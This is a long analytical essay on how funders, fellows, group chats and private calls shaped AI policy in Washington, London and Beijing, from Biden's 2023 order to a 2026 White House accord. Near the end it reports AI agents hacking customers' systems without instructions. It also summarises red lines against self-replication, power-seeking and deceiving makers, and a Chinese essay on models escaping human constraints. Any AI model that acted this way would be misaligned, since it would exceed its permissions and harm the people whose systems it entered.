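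Stretton's rule would keep both groups of fellows away from AI legislation. If the AAAS fellows are acceptable because a respected society selects them, Horizon's independence from its donors deserves some weight too. Anyone who distrusts Horizon because of its funding should be at least as suspicious of fellows whose posts depend on Nvidia or Google.

Congressional offices compete for such help. In 2019, according to Open Philanthropy, 100 offices were interested in 30 AAAS congressional fellows. A third programme, TechCongress, reports in *Where They're Serving* that it placed 15 technologists in 2026. Funders outside the safety network had already paid for expertise in the executive branch. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office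 while Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies. Venkatasubramanian thought Open Philanthropy was following the same "playbook".

### Who shaped the 2023 executive order?

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, is the best American case for testing the safety network's influence with process tracing, because it had legal force and several people have described how it came about.

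The most important evidence concerns RAND, a large research organisation that does much of its work for the government. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had been CSET's founding director and then a senior technology official in Biden's White House. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, had also worked in the White House. In April 2023 he emailed members of a network of policy groups a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the document was unfinished.

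A few days before Biden signed the order, Matheny told a meeting inside RAND that its analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action expected the following week. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out the case against RAND in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited a Politico report that Alstott and others at RAND gave the White House substantial written drafts, mainly for Section 4, which covers safety and security. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND's own statements support Cruz's central claim that RAND helped with the order, though his letter is partisan and wrongly describes Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of AI companies.

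Cruz also claimed that the order adopted all six proposals from Alstott's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), but the two texts match less closely than he claimed.

| Alstott's proposal | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Large computing clusters should be reported and secured, and their operators should identify customers doing very large computations | Required reports on large clusters, and proposed identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies |
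| Developers should protect models from theft, perhaps starting with models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Used the same threshold, but told developers to report their security measures instead of setting standards for them |
| Independent assessors should test such models, and unsafe ones could be held back | Told developers to report the results of their own safety tests, with no power to stop a release |
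| Companies should be able to share safety problems under legal protection | Created no general protection of this kind |
| Companies that sell synthetic genes should check who their customers are | Called for a screening system, backed mainly by conditions on federal research funding |
| Sellers should screen synthetic genetic material for dangerous sequences | Did so through the same screening system |

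The most striking match is the threshold of 10^26 calculations used to train a model. No company had yet deployed a model trained with that many, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Two groups could have picked the number independently, since it is a round figure well above what any existing model was thought to have needed. The testimony also doesn't establish who suggested it first. If RAND was already helping with drafts in September, Alstott might have taken the figure from the White House's text instead of supplying it. RAND's dated drafts would be conclusive evidence of its influence if they contained wording that first appeared there and then survived into the order.

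RAND probably supplied some of the order's text. The claim passes the available hoop tests, which check for evidence that should exist if it is true. Alstott had written down similar ideas by April, he and Matheny knew people in the White House, and RAND was in contact with officials before the order was finished. The larger claim, that the order would have been very different without the safety network, has more rival explanations.

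ChatGPT had made AI a political issue within months, and Biden took a personal interest. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that he saw fake images of himself and his dog and heard cloned voices, which led him to prioritise labelling AI-generated content. He also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, joked that it gave him "plenty more to worry about" if he had not already been worried.

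The order also built on promises that leading AI developers made to the White House in July 2023 to test models before release, protect them from theft and share information about risks. It made some of this information-sharing compulsory, under a 1950 law on defence production. The White House said in July that it was already working on an order, so a similar one would probably have appeared without RAND's help.

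Security officials had their own reasons to want reports on powerful models. The government had begun restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Its reporting rules gave the defence, state and energy departments and the director of national intelligence a say in which models and computers to cover, according to a table by the law firm Brownstein. Matheny (2023) had presented AI to the Senate in March as a national security issue, with biological weapons and disinformation among the threats. Nathan and Hyams's interviewee had recommended more or less this translation, because a security official can act on the danger of a biological weapon without accepting any forecast of human extinction.

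Labour and civil rights groups pushed for other priorities, and the order covered privacy, discrimination and workers' rights as well as safety. An order this broad could not have come from one network. It left out the safety network's more ambitious idea, a licence for building advanced AI. Members of the network disagreed about licensing. Altman had asked Congress for it, while Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed it.

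### Money and people behind the order

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in the spring of 2023 for work on advanced AI. Matheny was free to decide how to spend it, according to Good Ventures' grant notice, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, and he used it for a training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a further $10.5 million in October, which came too late to explain much of the drafting. RAND says that no funder can influence its findings. Matheny had also worked on the dangers of new technologies for years before the grants, so the money more plausibly paid for extra staff than changed his opinions.

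CSET provided a second route into the White House. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses documents obtained under freedom of information law to show that Matheny, while an official, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Buchanan became a key figure in the restrictions on chip exports and later the White House's special adviser on AI. Georgetown University kept paying his salary, and the federal government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for Buchanan's work in government, although Open Philanthropy had provided nearly all of CSET's funding. Buchanan said that he followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

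The documents show patronage in the ordinary sense of a senior official hiring someone he knows and trusts. They do not show whether Matheny changed Buchanan's views. Buchanan had studied AI and security at CSET for years, and Matheny probably chose him for what he already thought and knew.

### What the repeal shows

President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. His administration argued that the order had "established unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership, as Fortune (2025) reported. At an earlier U.S. House hearing, a member from South Carolina had called the reporting rules "quite frankly, illegal", arguing that the law behind them was meant for wars and emergencies. She noted that the attorneys general of 20 states agreed. RAND had itself warned in April 2024 that a new president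 could overturn the order, and recommended that Congress pass more permanent legislation.

The repeal is strong evidence that the policy was fragile, but weak evidence about who had caused the policy. Trump would probably have revoked the order even if civil rights groups had written all of it, and their provisions were revoked with the rest. The policy was fragile because it was made by executive order. A few sympathetic officials can get an idea into an order within months without persuading a majority in Congress, so their successors can also remove it in a day without Congress. The safety network lost access much as lobbyists do when a senator they know retires.

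According to Pirate Wires, most of Biden's senior AI staff moved to universities and think tanks, and some went to AI companies. They can advise a later administration, much as Team B's members did after Jimmy Carter ignored them.

### London: from a newspaper article to a government institute

British policy changed faster. In March 2023 the government published a plan for regulating AI that relied on existing regulators and contained little about extinction. On 13 April Ian Hogarth, an investor in dozens of AI start-ups, published an article in the Financial Times headed "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". By the end of November Britain had hosted an international summit, set up a research institute and secured a declaration signed by 28 countries and the European Union.

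| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | The government announces a taskforce on foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT |
| 13 April | Hogarth's article appears |
| 24 April | The taskforce receives £100 million |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis |
| June | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety and appoints Hogarth to chair the taskforce |
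| August | Sunak names Matt Clifford and the diplomat Jonathan Black as his representatives for the summit |
| 26 October | Sunak announces an AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place at Bletchley Park |

The government announced the taskforce before Hogarth's article appeared, so the article cannot have caused it. It is much more plausible that he influenced its purpose. Ministers had first presented the taskforce largely as a way to build up Britain's own AI capability, but under Hogarth it mainly tested other people's models for dangerous abilities. He recruited researchers from AI companies and universities, and the team became the core of the institute.

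Clifford was a broker who knew both founders and officials. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies, and he chaired a government agency that funds ambitious research. He and Black spent the months before Bletchley negotiating with governments and companies over who would come and what they would sign. The Chinese government sent a vice-minister, despite objections from some of Sunak's own party, and signed the declaration, which included a warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models.

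The government needed access to the AI companies' models, which the heads of those companies could grant. After the May meeting, Downing Street said that Sunak and his guests had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". In June Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. Without that access, the taskforce would have had to study systems already on public sale. The companies also benefited, since a voluntary arrangement with a friendly institute was less burdensome than a law.

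Politico's September 2023 article *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans* attributed the change of direction partly to people linked to effective altruism. A month later, Politico's American investigation went further, saying that researchers affiliated with the movement "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. The taskforce's advisory board suggests a more mixed picture. It included Yoshua Bengio and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but also a deputy national security adviser and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

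Sunak set out the government's position in a speech before the summit, saying that in the most unlikely but extreme cases people could lose control of AI completely. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet, because some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that the state needed its own experts because companies should not mark their own homework. A minister could accept this case for finding out more with a p(doom) of either 1% or 50%. Sunak also had political reasons to act. Google DeepMind had its headquarters in London, and after leaving the European Union, Britain was looking for fields in which it could lead.

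The institute has lasted longer than Biden's order. It survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in July 2024. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security, and to leave out bias and freedom of speech. It has a budget, a staff and working relationships with the companies, which are harder to undo than an executive order. But Britain still has no dedicated AI law. The safety network helped create an organisation that can study dangerous models and warn about them but cannot stop a company from releasing one.

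### Beijing: scientists talking to scientists

Chinese officials are much harder to reach from abroad, and foreign funders cannot place fellows in their offices. The main informal channel is between scientists. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading Chinese and Western researchers, much as the Pugwash conferences did for nuclear weapons. Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

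At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, which were more specific than anything many Western governments had said. Under these, a system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive its makers about its abilities.

Some of the Chinese participants have access to their government that few Western academics could match. Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing and received a letter of praise from Xi Jinping in June 2024. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, chairs a national expert committee on AI governance and has advised China's cabinet. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences spoke about AI risk at the UN Security Council in 2023. These connections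 show that people who worry about losing control of AI can get a hearing, but Xi's letter was about Yao's teaching and research and doesn't indicate that Xi shares his fears.

Chinese policy documents use language close to that of the dialogues, but much of it is older. In September 2021, two years before the first meeting, Xue's committee published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control. The dialogues therefore cannot have introduced that idea to Chinese policy, although it also appears in the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi launched in October 2023. The words can also mean something different to a Chinese official. *Anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", and a government that censors political speech has its own reasons to want AI it can control.

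Later documents are more specific. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety, and that September a national standards body published a framework that mentioned the risk of AI escaping human control. A second version in 2025 discussed that risk at greater length. The most direct statement so far is *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November 2026 essay in the party's theory journal Qiushi. It warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

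The sequence fits a belief that moved from scientists to officials, and from general principles to particular dangers, but it fits other explanations almost as well. By 2026 Chinese companies were building models nearly as capable as the best American ones, and their engineers could see worrying behaviour for themselves. Officials in Beijing also read the safety reports that American companies and the British institute publish. A government may also adopt an argument because it suits its interests, as in the case of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. China's leaders want a larger say in international rules for AI, and talk of a shared danger gives them a reason to ask for it.

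An essay is also much weaker evidence of an effect on policy than a rule. The strongest evidence would be a Chinese regulation requiring companies to test for one of the red lines, together with a record of who proposed it. China's best-known binding rules on AI cover content, labelling and the registration of services. In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but diplomats had worked on this for months, and both armed forces had obvious reasons to want it.

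### From private persuasion to public campaigning

In 2023 the safety network directed most of its political effort at people who already had power. Venkatasubramanian described the mood in Washington as "we get one shot", after which Congress would stop paying attention. The repeal of Biden's order made that approach look riskier, because the network had lost its allies in the White House and had no large body of voters to defend what those allies had done.

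By autumn 2025, some of the network's best-known members had begun to address the public directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. The Future of Life Institute then collected signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included scientists, religious leaders, entertainers, and politicians from the left and right.

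When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction, public attention to the danger rose sharply, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

In October Bengio published an essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, whose advice to researchers reverses the old argument that careful people should work inside the leading laboratories. The leaders surveyed before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security had likewise wanted extra resources for advocacy and policy more than for technical research.

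Public campaigns have drawbacks for a group that depends on its reputation for expertise. In Haas's theory, experts have influence because officials think they have relevant knowledge, and a slogan that voters can remember leaves out most of that knowledge. Campaigners also have to share the cause with people who support it for different reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, came to the subject as a left-wing politician who has long campaigned against the power of large companies. His bill has not become law.

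The older approach has grown at the same time. In July 2026 Horizon advertised an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to put experienced people into executive branch offices as quickly as possible. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists salaries of $170,000 to more than $200,000 for fellows and at least $250,000 for senior fellows. Zwetsloot had said in 2023 that paying too much would attract people unwilling to live on a government salary, but these fellows are supposed to be useful from their first day.

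## How do private chats, calls and dinners shape AI policy now?

Private messages and phone calls usually leave no record that outsiders can read, unlike fellowships, which can be traced through grant notices and job titles. Most of what the public knows about the acceleration network's contacts with Donald Trump's White House therefore comes from participants who later described them, often anonymously.

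### The group chats around Marc Andreessen

Semafor's *The group chats that changed America* (2025) draws on conversations with about 20 people who had belonged to private chats centred on the investor Marc Andreessen. The chats took off in the spring of 2020, when Sriram Krishnan, then a consultant, set up a WhatsApp group called "Build" for about a dozen prominent people in Silicon Valley. Andreessen loved it, and within a year Krishnan had started dozens more, on subjects from design to AI. The entrepreneur Erik Torenberg separately founded other groups, including political ones on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

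The membership moved to the right over time. In July 2020 a Signal group called "Everything Is Fine" brought together Andreessen, the conservative activist Chris Rufo and liberal writers who had signed a public letter in Harper's magazine. It broke up a year later, after two of the writers criticised laws against teaching critical race theory. In May 2022 Andreessen asked the writer Richard Hanania to assemble a chat of "smart right-wing people". Torenberg's largest group, Chatham House, began in 2024 and had about 300 members by April 2025. They included the economist Larry Summers, the Democratic billionaire Mark Cuban and the investor David Sacks, who had become Trump's AI czar.

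Members could set messages to disappear after as little as 30 seconds. Krishnan wrote that every group needs one or two people who talk a lot, and that a good organiser stops them from taking over. Andreessen was one of the big talkers in many groups, and one correspondent had the impression that he was active in a hundred at once.

Participants disagree about who changed whose mind. Rufo said he joined to "radicalize tech elites", whom he saw as likely partners for the right. Hanania recalled that Andreessen "radicalized over time". Hanania had set up the chat himself but came to see it as a "vehicle for groupthink". A friend of Andreessen's said it was Hanania who had changed. Another participant had watched writers shift their opinions towards those of the billionaires in the group. Like-minded people seeking each other out could also explain much of the agreement, since someone who asks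 for a chat of right-wing people has probably begun to move right already.

The writer Thomas Chatterton Williams, a former member of one group, noticed that its members' conversations with one another could lead outsiders to count one source twice. He said someone reading their posts and articles would think "everyone was arriving at conclusions independently".

The chats are good evidence that investors and future officials knew one another well and came to support Trump while in contact with one another, but none of this establishes an effect on AI policy. The political subjects that participants remembered from the early chats were employees' demands for public statements on race and gender, and how to defeat San Francisco's district attorney. One of Krishnan's groups was about AI, and he later became the White House's senior policy adviser on it, but that connection doesn't show that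 the group influenced policy. No participant described a decision about AI that began in a chat, and most of the messages no longer exist.

### From a podcast to the White House

Sacks also co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast on which four technology investors discuss business and politics. He was AI czar for Trump's first year back in office, under ethics waivers that covered his investments. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) names him and Krishnan as key architects of the administration's AI agenda.

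That agenda took shape quickly. On 23 January 2025 Trump ordered officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan, which described a race for "global dominance" and favoured leaving companies alone. The podcast helped to host the launch. Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks and his co-hosts went through the plan on stage in Washington and interviewed guests including Vice-President JD Vance and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

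Sacks's appointment cannot have caused the first of these decisions on its own. In July 2024, five months before Trump gave Sacks the job, the Republican platform had already promised to repeal Biden's AI order. Sacks may have had some influence earlier, though, since he hosted a fundraiser for Trump that June. The Action Plan is stronger evidence of influence, because Sacks and Krishnan were in office while officials wrote it and it matched what both had argued in public. But a president who already disliked regulation would probably have chosen similar advisers and signed a similar plan, so their posts alone don't show how much they influenced Trump.

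By June 2026 Sacks had stepped back from daily work and Krishnan was preparing to leave. Axios found that influence was passing to a wider group of officials, including Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Yet the *All-In* circle kept its access. In *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, Basu (2026) describes Sacks as co-chair of the president's science council, where another host, David Friedberg, sat alongside Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg. A third host, Chamath Palihapitiya, was rumoured to be a candidate for a new AI post. The fourth, Jason Calacanis, often criticised Trump on other subjects. A White House spokesman said that Trump had always listened to a variety of experts, and that his open line to technology leaders had helped the United States widen its lead.

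### The order Trump did not sign in May

The best evidence that private calls changed American AI policy comes from May 2026. A highly capable Anthropic model called Mythos had alarmed White House officials, who drafted an executive order with a 90-day period for reviewing the most advanced models before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May.

Trump cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already travelling to Washington. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, which draws on The Washington Post, attributes the decision to phone calls from Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks. Semafor named the same three people, citing "people familiar with the matter". Trump publicly said he cancelled because he did not like the draft and did not want to threaten America's lead over China.

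Early in June he signed a revised order that, according to PPC Land, cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Basu reports that Sacks and industry leaders had warned that three months was a very long time in AI development and could slow American companies while China raced ahead.

This sequence passes the obvious hoop tests. The objections came before the cancellation, and the part of the order that changed was the part the callers are known to have attacked. Trump also repeated their argument about China when he explained the cancellation. It is unclear how much they had to persuade him. Semafor's sources said the push worked because it appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice-president's office who already wanted AI to move fast. The calls may have settled an argument inside the White House, much as Lindemann's memorandum helped the side that already favoured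 bombing German cities. Trump still signed a weaker version of the order less than two weeks later.

The May draft does not fit well with The Next Web's account of the episode as part of a pattern in which binding reviews become voluntary after officials hear from the industry. In *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Kahn (2026) reports that the industry feared a voluntary review would become compulsory, which implies that the draft was already voluntary. Showing that industry contact weakens proposals would also require a comparison with proposals that weakened without it, because officials often water down their own drafts.

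### A regulator on the table in August

On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House and produced a voluntary framework for frontier models. They kept the text private, which annoyed smaller AI companies that had not attended (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

Some officials wanted to go further and set up a national AI regulator. The News International compares the plan to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers. Trump's call with Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August was about this plan. Two anonymous accounts of the call differ. A senior White House official said Zuckerberg opposed the regulator, while another person familiar with the call said he did not ask Trump to change his position, only to choose like-minded appointees. Meta declined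 to comment.

Politico and Business Insider, which have the same owner, both published the story and seem to have shared the reporting. Readers who saw it in both places might think two newsrooms had confirmed it separately.

### September 2026, day by day

Alarm about AI in early September helped bring about an agreement by the end of the month. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned of extinction, the *All-In* hosts spent much of their next episode describing the reaction as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. Amodei, Sam Altman and Musk then asked the industry to slow down. Musk had been one of the callers who stopped the May order, so it would be a mistake to assign people permanently to one camp.

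*Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump rejected the slowdown, telling journalists at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins. Meanwhile, senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, according to the Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026).

| Date | Event | Basis |
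|---|---|---|
| About 9 September | Coxon's warnings reach Washington | Public statements |
| About 11 September | *All-In* episode attacks the reaction to them | Published episode |
| About 12 September | Amodei, Altman and Musk ask for slower development | Public statements |
| By 14 September | Trump rejects a slowdown in Ireland | Remarks to reporters |
| 14 September | Trump phones Huang, who is on stage at the *All-In* Summit, and calls fears of catastrophe a "hoax" | Live audience |
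| 19–20 September | Trump announces a new senior AI post | Public announcement |
| Week of 21 September | A memo against effective altruism circulates in the White House | Document obtained by Axios |
| Same week | Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, discuss AI at the state dinner for Xi Jinping | Anonymous sources |
| 27 September | Trump and Amodei have dinner at the White House, their first meeting in person | Press report |
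| 29 September | Executives have lunch with Trump and agree to the accord | Public event, with anonymous accounts of the private talks |

The call to Huang is the best documented of the year because an audience heard it. But it is poor evidence of influence on Trump, who placed the call and did most of the persuading.

### Who wrote the accord, and what is in it

Gold traced the accord to the state dinner, citing one anonymous source, and two more sources confirmed it. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped gather support among the guests. Politico confirmed the account with five unnamed people, who described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Stan notes that two of them credited Huang and administration officials with helping to shape the text. Some of Politico's five may also have spoken to Gold, so the two reports may rest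 on fewer than eight sources.

Officials also took part in the last stage. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, relayed by 凤凰网's *黄仁勋等科技领袖私下游说Anthropic CEO 质疑AI警告过于极端* (2026), a smaller group of executives and White House aides settled the principles in the Roosevelt Room. The Journal also reported that Zuckerberg had been talking often to Trump and to Lutnick, whose department oversees a government unit that tests AI models. So the accord probably had one main author and several editors, including people whose job was to regulate the companies.

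The result is a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the signatories accept "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord has no penalties and originally had no timetable. It mentions possible future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for stricter rules.

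*Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". This arrangement is much less than a national regulator, because the signatories hire their own auditors and their own directors read the reports. The accord therefore did not create the body that some officials had wanted in August, though it did not rule one out.

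The accord's supporters immediately disagreed about how much it had settled. Sacks, who was advising Trump, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Zuckerberg used almost the same words as Amodei, but at lunch he had answered Amodei's safety concerns by saying the best solution was for the whole industry to carry out these principles.

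On 3 December Trump's AI task force met the accord's six signatories, who agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. The Jerusalem Post reports that they also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and that they would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. A conversation at a dinner in September has led to commitments that outsiders can check, though nobody can enforce them.

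A smaller decision from 29 September, the day of the accord, is easier to trace. Trump signed an order telling the government to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". Huang had led the push for the new name, according to *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026). The odd wording makes a coincidence unlikely, and no other group had an obvious reason to ask for it. However, a name change is easy for the government to grant, so this one doesn't show whether Huang could have obtained a change that mattered more.

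### The campaign against effective altruism

In the same weeks, Trump's allies tried to turn effective altruism into a political insult. These attacks had started in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, accused the company of cloaking itself in the rhetoric of effective altruism. In October 2025, Sacks had already accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to get regulation that suited it.

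The memo that circulated in September was more systematic. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a Trump political adviser outside the White House wrote the memo with the president in mind. According to the memo, effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts shrimp ahead of families. It names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and calls their connections to it "the Anthropic knot".

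Some of those connections are real, including Daniela Amodei's marriage to Holden Karnofsky and the early money from effective altruists. But the memo's author treats them as proof of the belief, although Dario Amodei says he is not a member of the movement. The movement also has critics outside the Republican Party. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that its claims about safety were "bullshit".

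The weakest part of the campaign is its claim that only a fringe worries about AI. Most Americans in Politico's poll saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Answering a poll doesn't commit anyone to act, and people who see a moderate risk may still put prices or jobs first when they vote. Still, one network's meetings did not produce a fear that most of the country shares.

The campaign also seems to have had little effect on Trump's willingness to meet Amodei. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting because, as one put it, "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. Within a week of the memo, the two men had had dinner and Trump was praising Amodei in front of reporters.

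Other executives were less friendly in private. According to the Journal's anonymous sources, Huang and others asked Amodei after the lunch on 29 September why he spoke in such extreme terms about what AI models could do. He replied that it was important to tell the public the truth about the models and not to play down the risks. The Journal does not report that either side persuaded the other.

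### Why did Trump change his position?

Between September and November Trump moved, inconsistently, from dismissing the danger to accepting some limits. Two weeks after the "hoax" call he announced the accord, and on 4 October he created the AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Early in November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

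These statements conflict less than they seem to. Someone can accept company audits while opposing a regulator with legal powers, and can think AI might cause serious damage without believing it will wipe people out. Trump's tone changed more than the policy did, so there is less to explain than one would think from the headlines.

Events are the most plausible explanation for the timing. In May, officials drafted a review after Mythos appeared. In September, they were under pressure because OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into customers' systems without instructions, according to CNA's *Trump to host Anthropic's Amodei, Nvidia's Huang, other AI execs* (2026). Both times, Trump moved towards oversight soon after a new capability had frightened people or something had gone wrong. Coxon, Amodei and others helped explain what the incidents meant, as Haas's theory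 would predict, but without the incidents they might have had no more success than the year before.

Advisers' influence explains more about the form of policy. After the calls in May, the review period shrank by two thirds. After the talks in September, the companies got a pledge that one of them had drafted. But these are only two cases, and Trump's own dislike of regulation would favour the same results. The successive drafts of the May order would help separate the two causes. If officials had already cut the review to 30 days before Sacks and the other callers complained, the calls would explain much less of the change.

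Public opinion gave Trump another reason to act before the midterm elections on 3 November. Opposition to data centres was growing in towns run by both parties, and Kahn reports that much of Trump's own movement favours regulating AI. On the day of the accord, Trump said that executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or reduce energy costs near their data centres. That promise was aimed at voters and did nothing about catastrophic risk. Politicians also faced pressure against regulation. Sacks has endorsed a campaign operation worth more than $100 million meant to punish candidates who want tougher rules.

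The rivalry with China alone cannot explain the change, because Trump used it to justify both kinds of decision. In May he gave it as his reason for cancelling the order. During Xi's visit in September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump then played this down, saying "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" China's main effect may have been accidental, since a dinner for Xi put Zuckerberg next to Johnson.

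### The same channels on other sides

Private access has also helped companies that wanted more regulation. One of Semafor's sources said OpenAI supported the May order. Others said the White House had quietly told OpenAI it could keep seeking state AI laws, although Trump had earlier signed an order threatening states that passed unwelcome ones. If they are right, a private assurance to one company softened a public policy. OpenAI could expect a say in the laws it was asking for, so its motives deserve the same scrutiny as Meta's.

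Liberals use private chats too. Semafor mentions Trump's liberal opponents coordinating on Signal, and compares the Andreessen groups to JournoList, an email list of several hundred people founded by the journalist Ezra Klein, which closed in 2010 after a leak. Semafor's reporter had belonged to JournoList and thought its critics were partly right that it encouraged conformity. In March 2026, news emerged of a Signal group of Democratic state legislators. State legislators can introduce bills themselves, so their chats can affect the law more directly than investors' chats can, but a researcher would still need to match the messages to the text of a bill to show that they did.

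Companies can also gain access by hiring people with political contacts. Meta, which suspended Trump's accounts after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, has since settled his lawsuit, ended its fact-checking programme and recruited executives he likes. Anthropic and OpenAI have also hired former Trump officials. In February 2026, the same month as its quarrel with the Pentagon, Anthropic put Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, on its board. Anthropic also has a programme for presidential candidates, which could give it contacts in the next administration whoever wins. If the lobbying studies are a guide, its contacts with Trump's circle will probably become less useful when he leaves the White House in January 2029, so it has good reason to want contacts with his possible successors as well.

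## Do these networks speed AI policy, or distort it?

Defenders of informal networks say these networks help governments act in time, while critics say they shift policy towards the views of whoever has access. Both could be true of the same decision, so "speed" and "distort" need testable definitions.

Speed here means the time from a written proposal to a formal decision, compared with the time for similar proposals that have no well-connected backers. The measure includes delays, because a network can also slow or kill a proposal.

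Distortion is the gap between the policy officials adopt and the one they would adopt, with the same values, after seeing a fair sample of the evidence. A fair sample includes the best work on each side and counts each independent source once. Researchers could test for distortion by randomly assigning half of a group of congressional aides to receive a balanced briefing and the other half to hear only from one network, then asking everyone to choose between the same bills.

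A policy can be unwelcome without being distorted. An official who cares most about economic growth may read all the evidence and still prefer light regulation. Conversely, a safety researcher may welcome a strict rule that officials adopted only because they had heard one side.

Biased advice doesn't always distort policy either. Suppose an official would require safety tests if the chance of catastrophe were above 10%, and would estimate that chance at 6% after hearing from a fair sample of experts. If a funder's dinner guests raise the estimate to 20%, the choice of guests has changed the policy. If the threshold were 3%, the official would have required the tests anyway. Advice would then distort the decision only if it pushed the estimate below the threshold, as an investor's guests would if they brought it down to 1%.

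Durability is how long a policy stays in force, and especially whether it outlasts the people who arranged it. It is the easiest of the three to check, because governments publish their repeals.

### How connections hurry a decision or stop one

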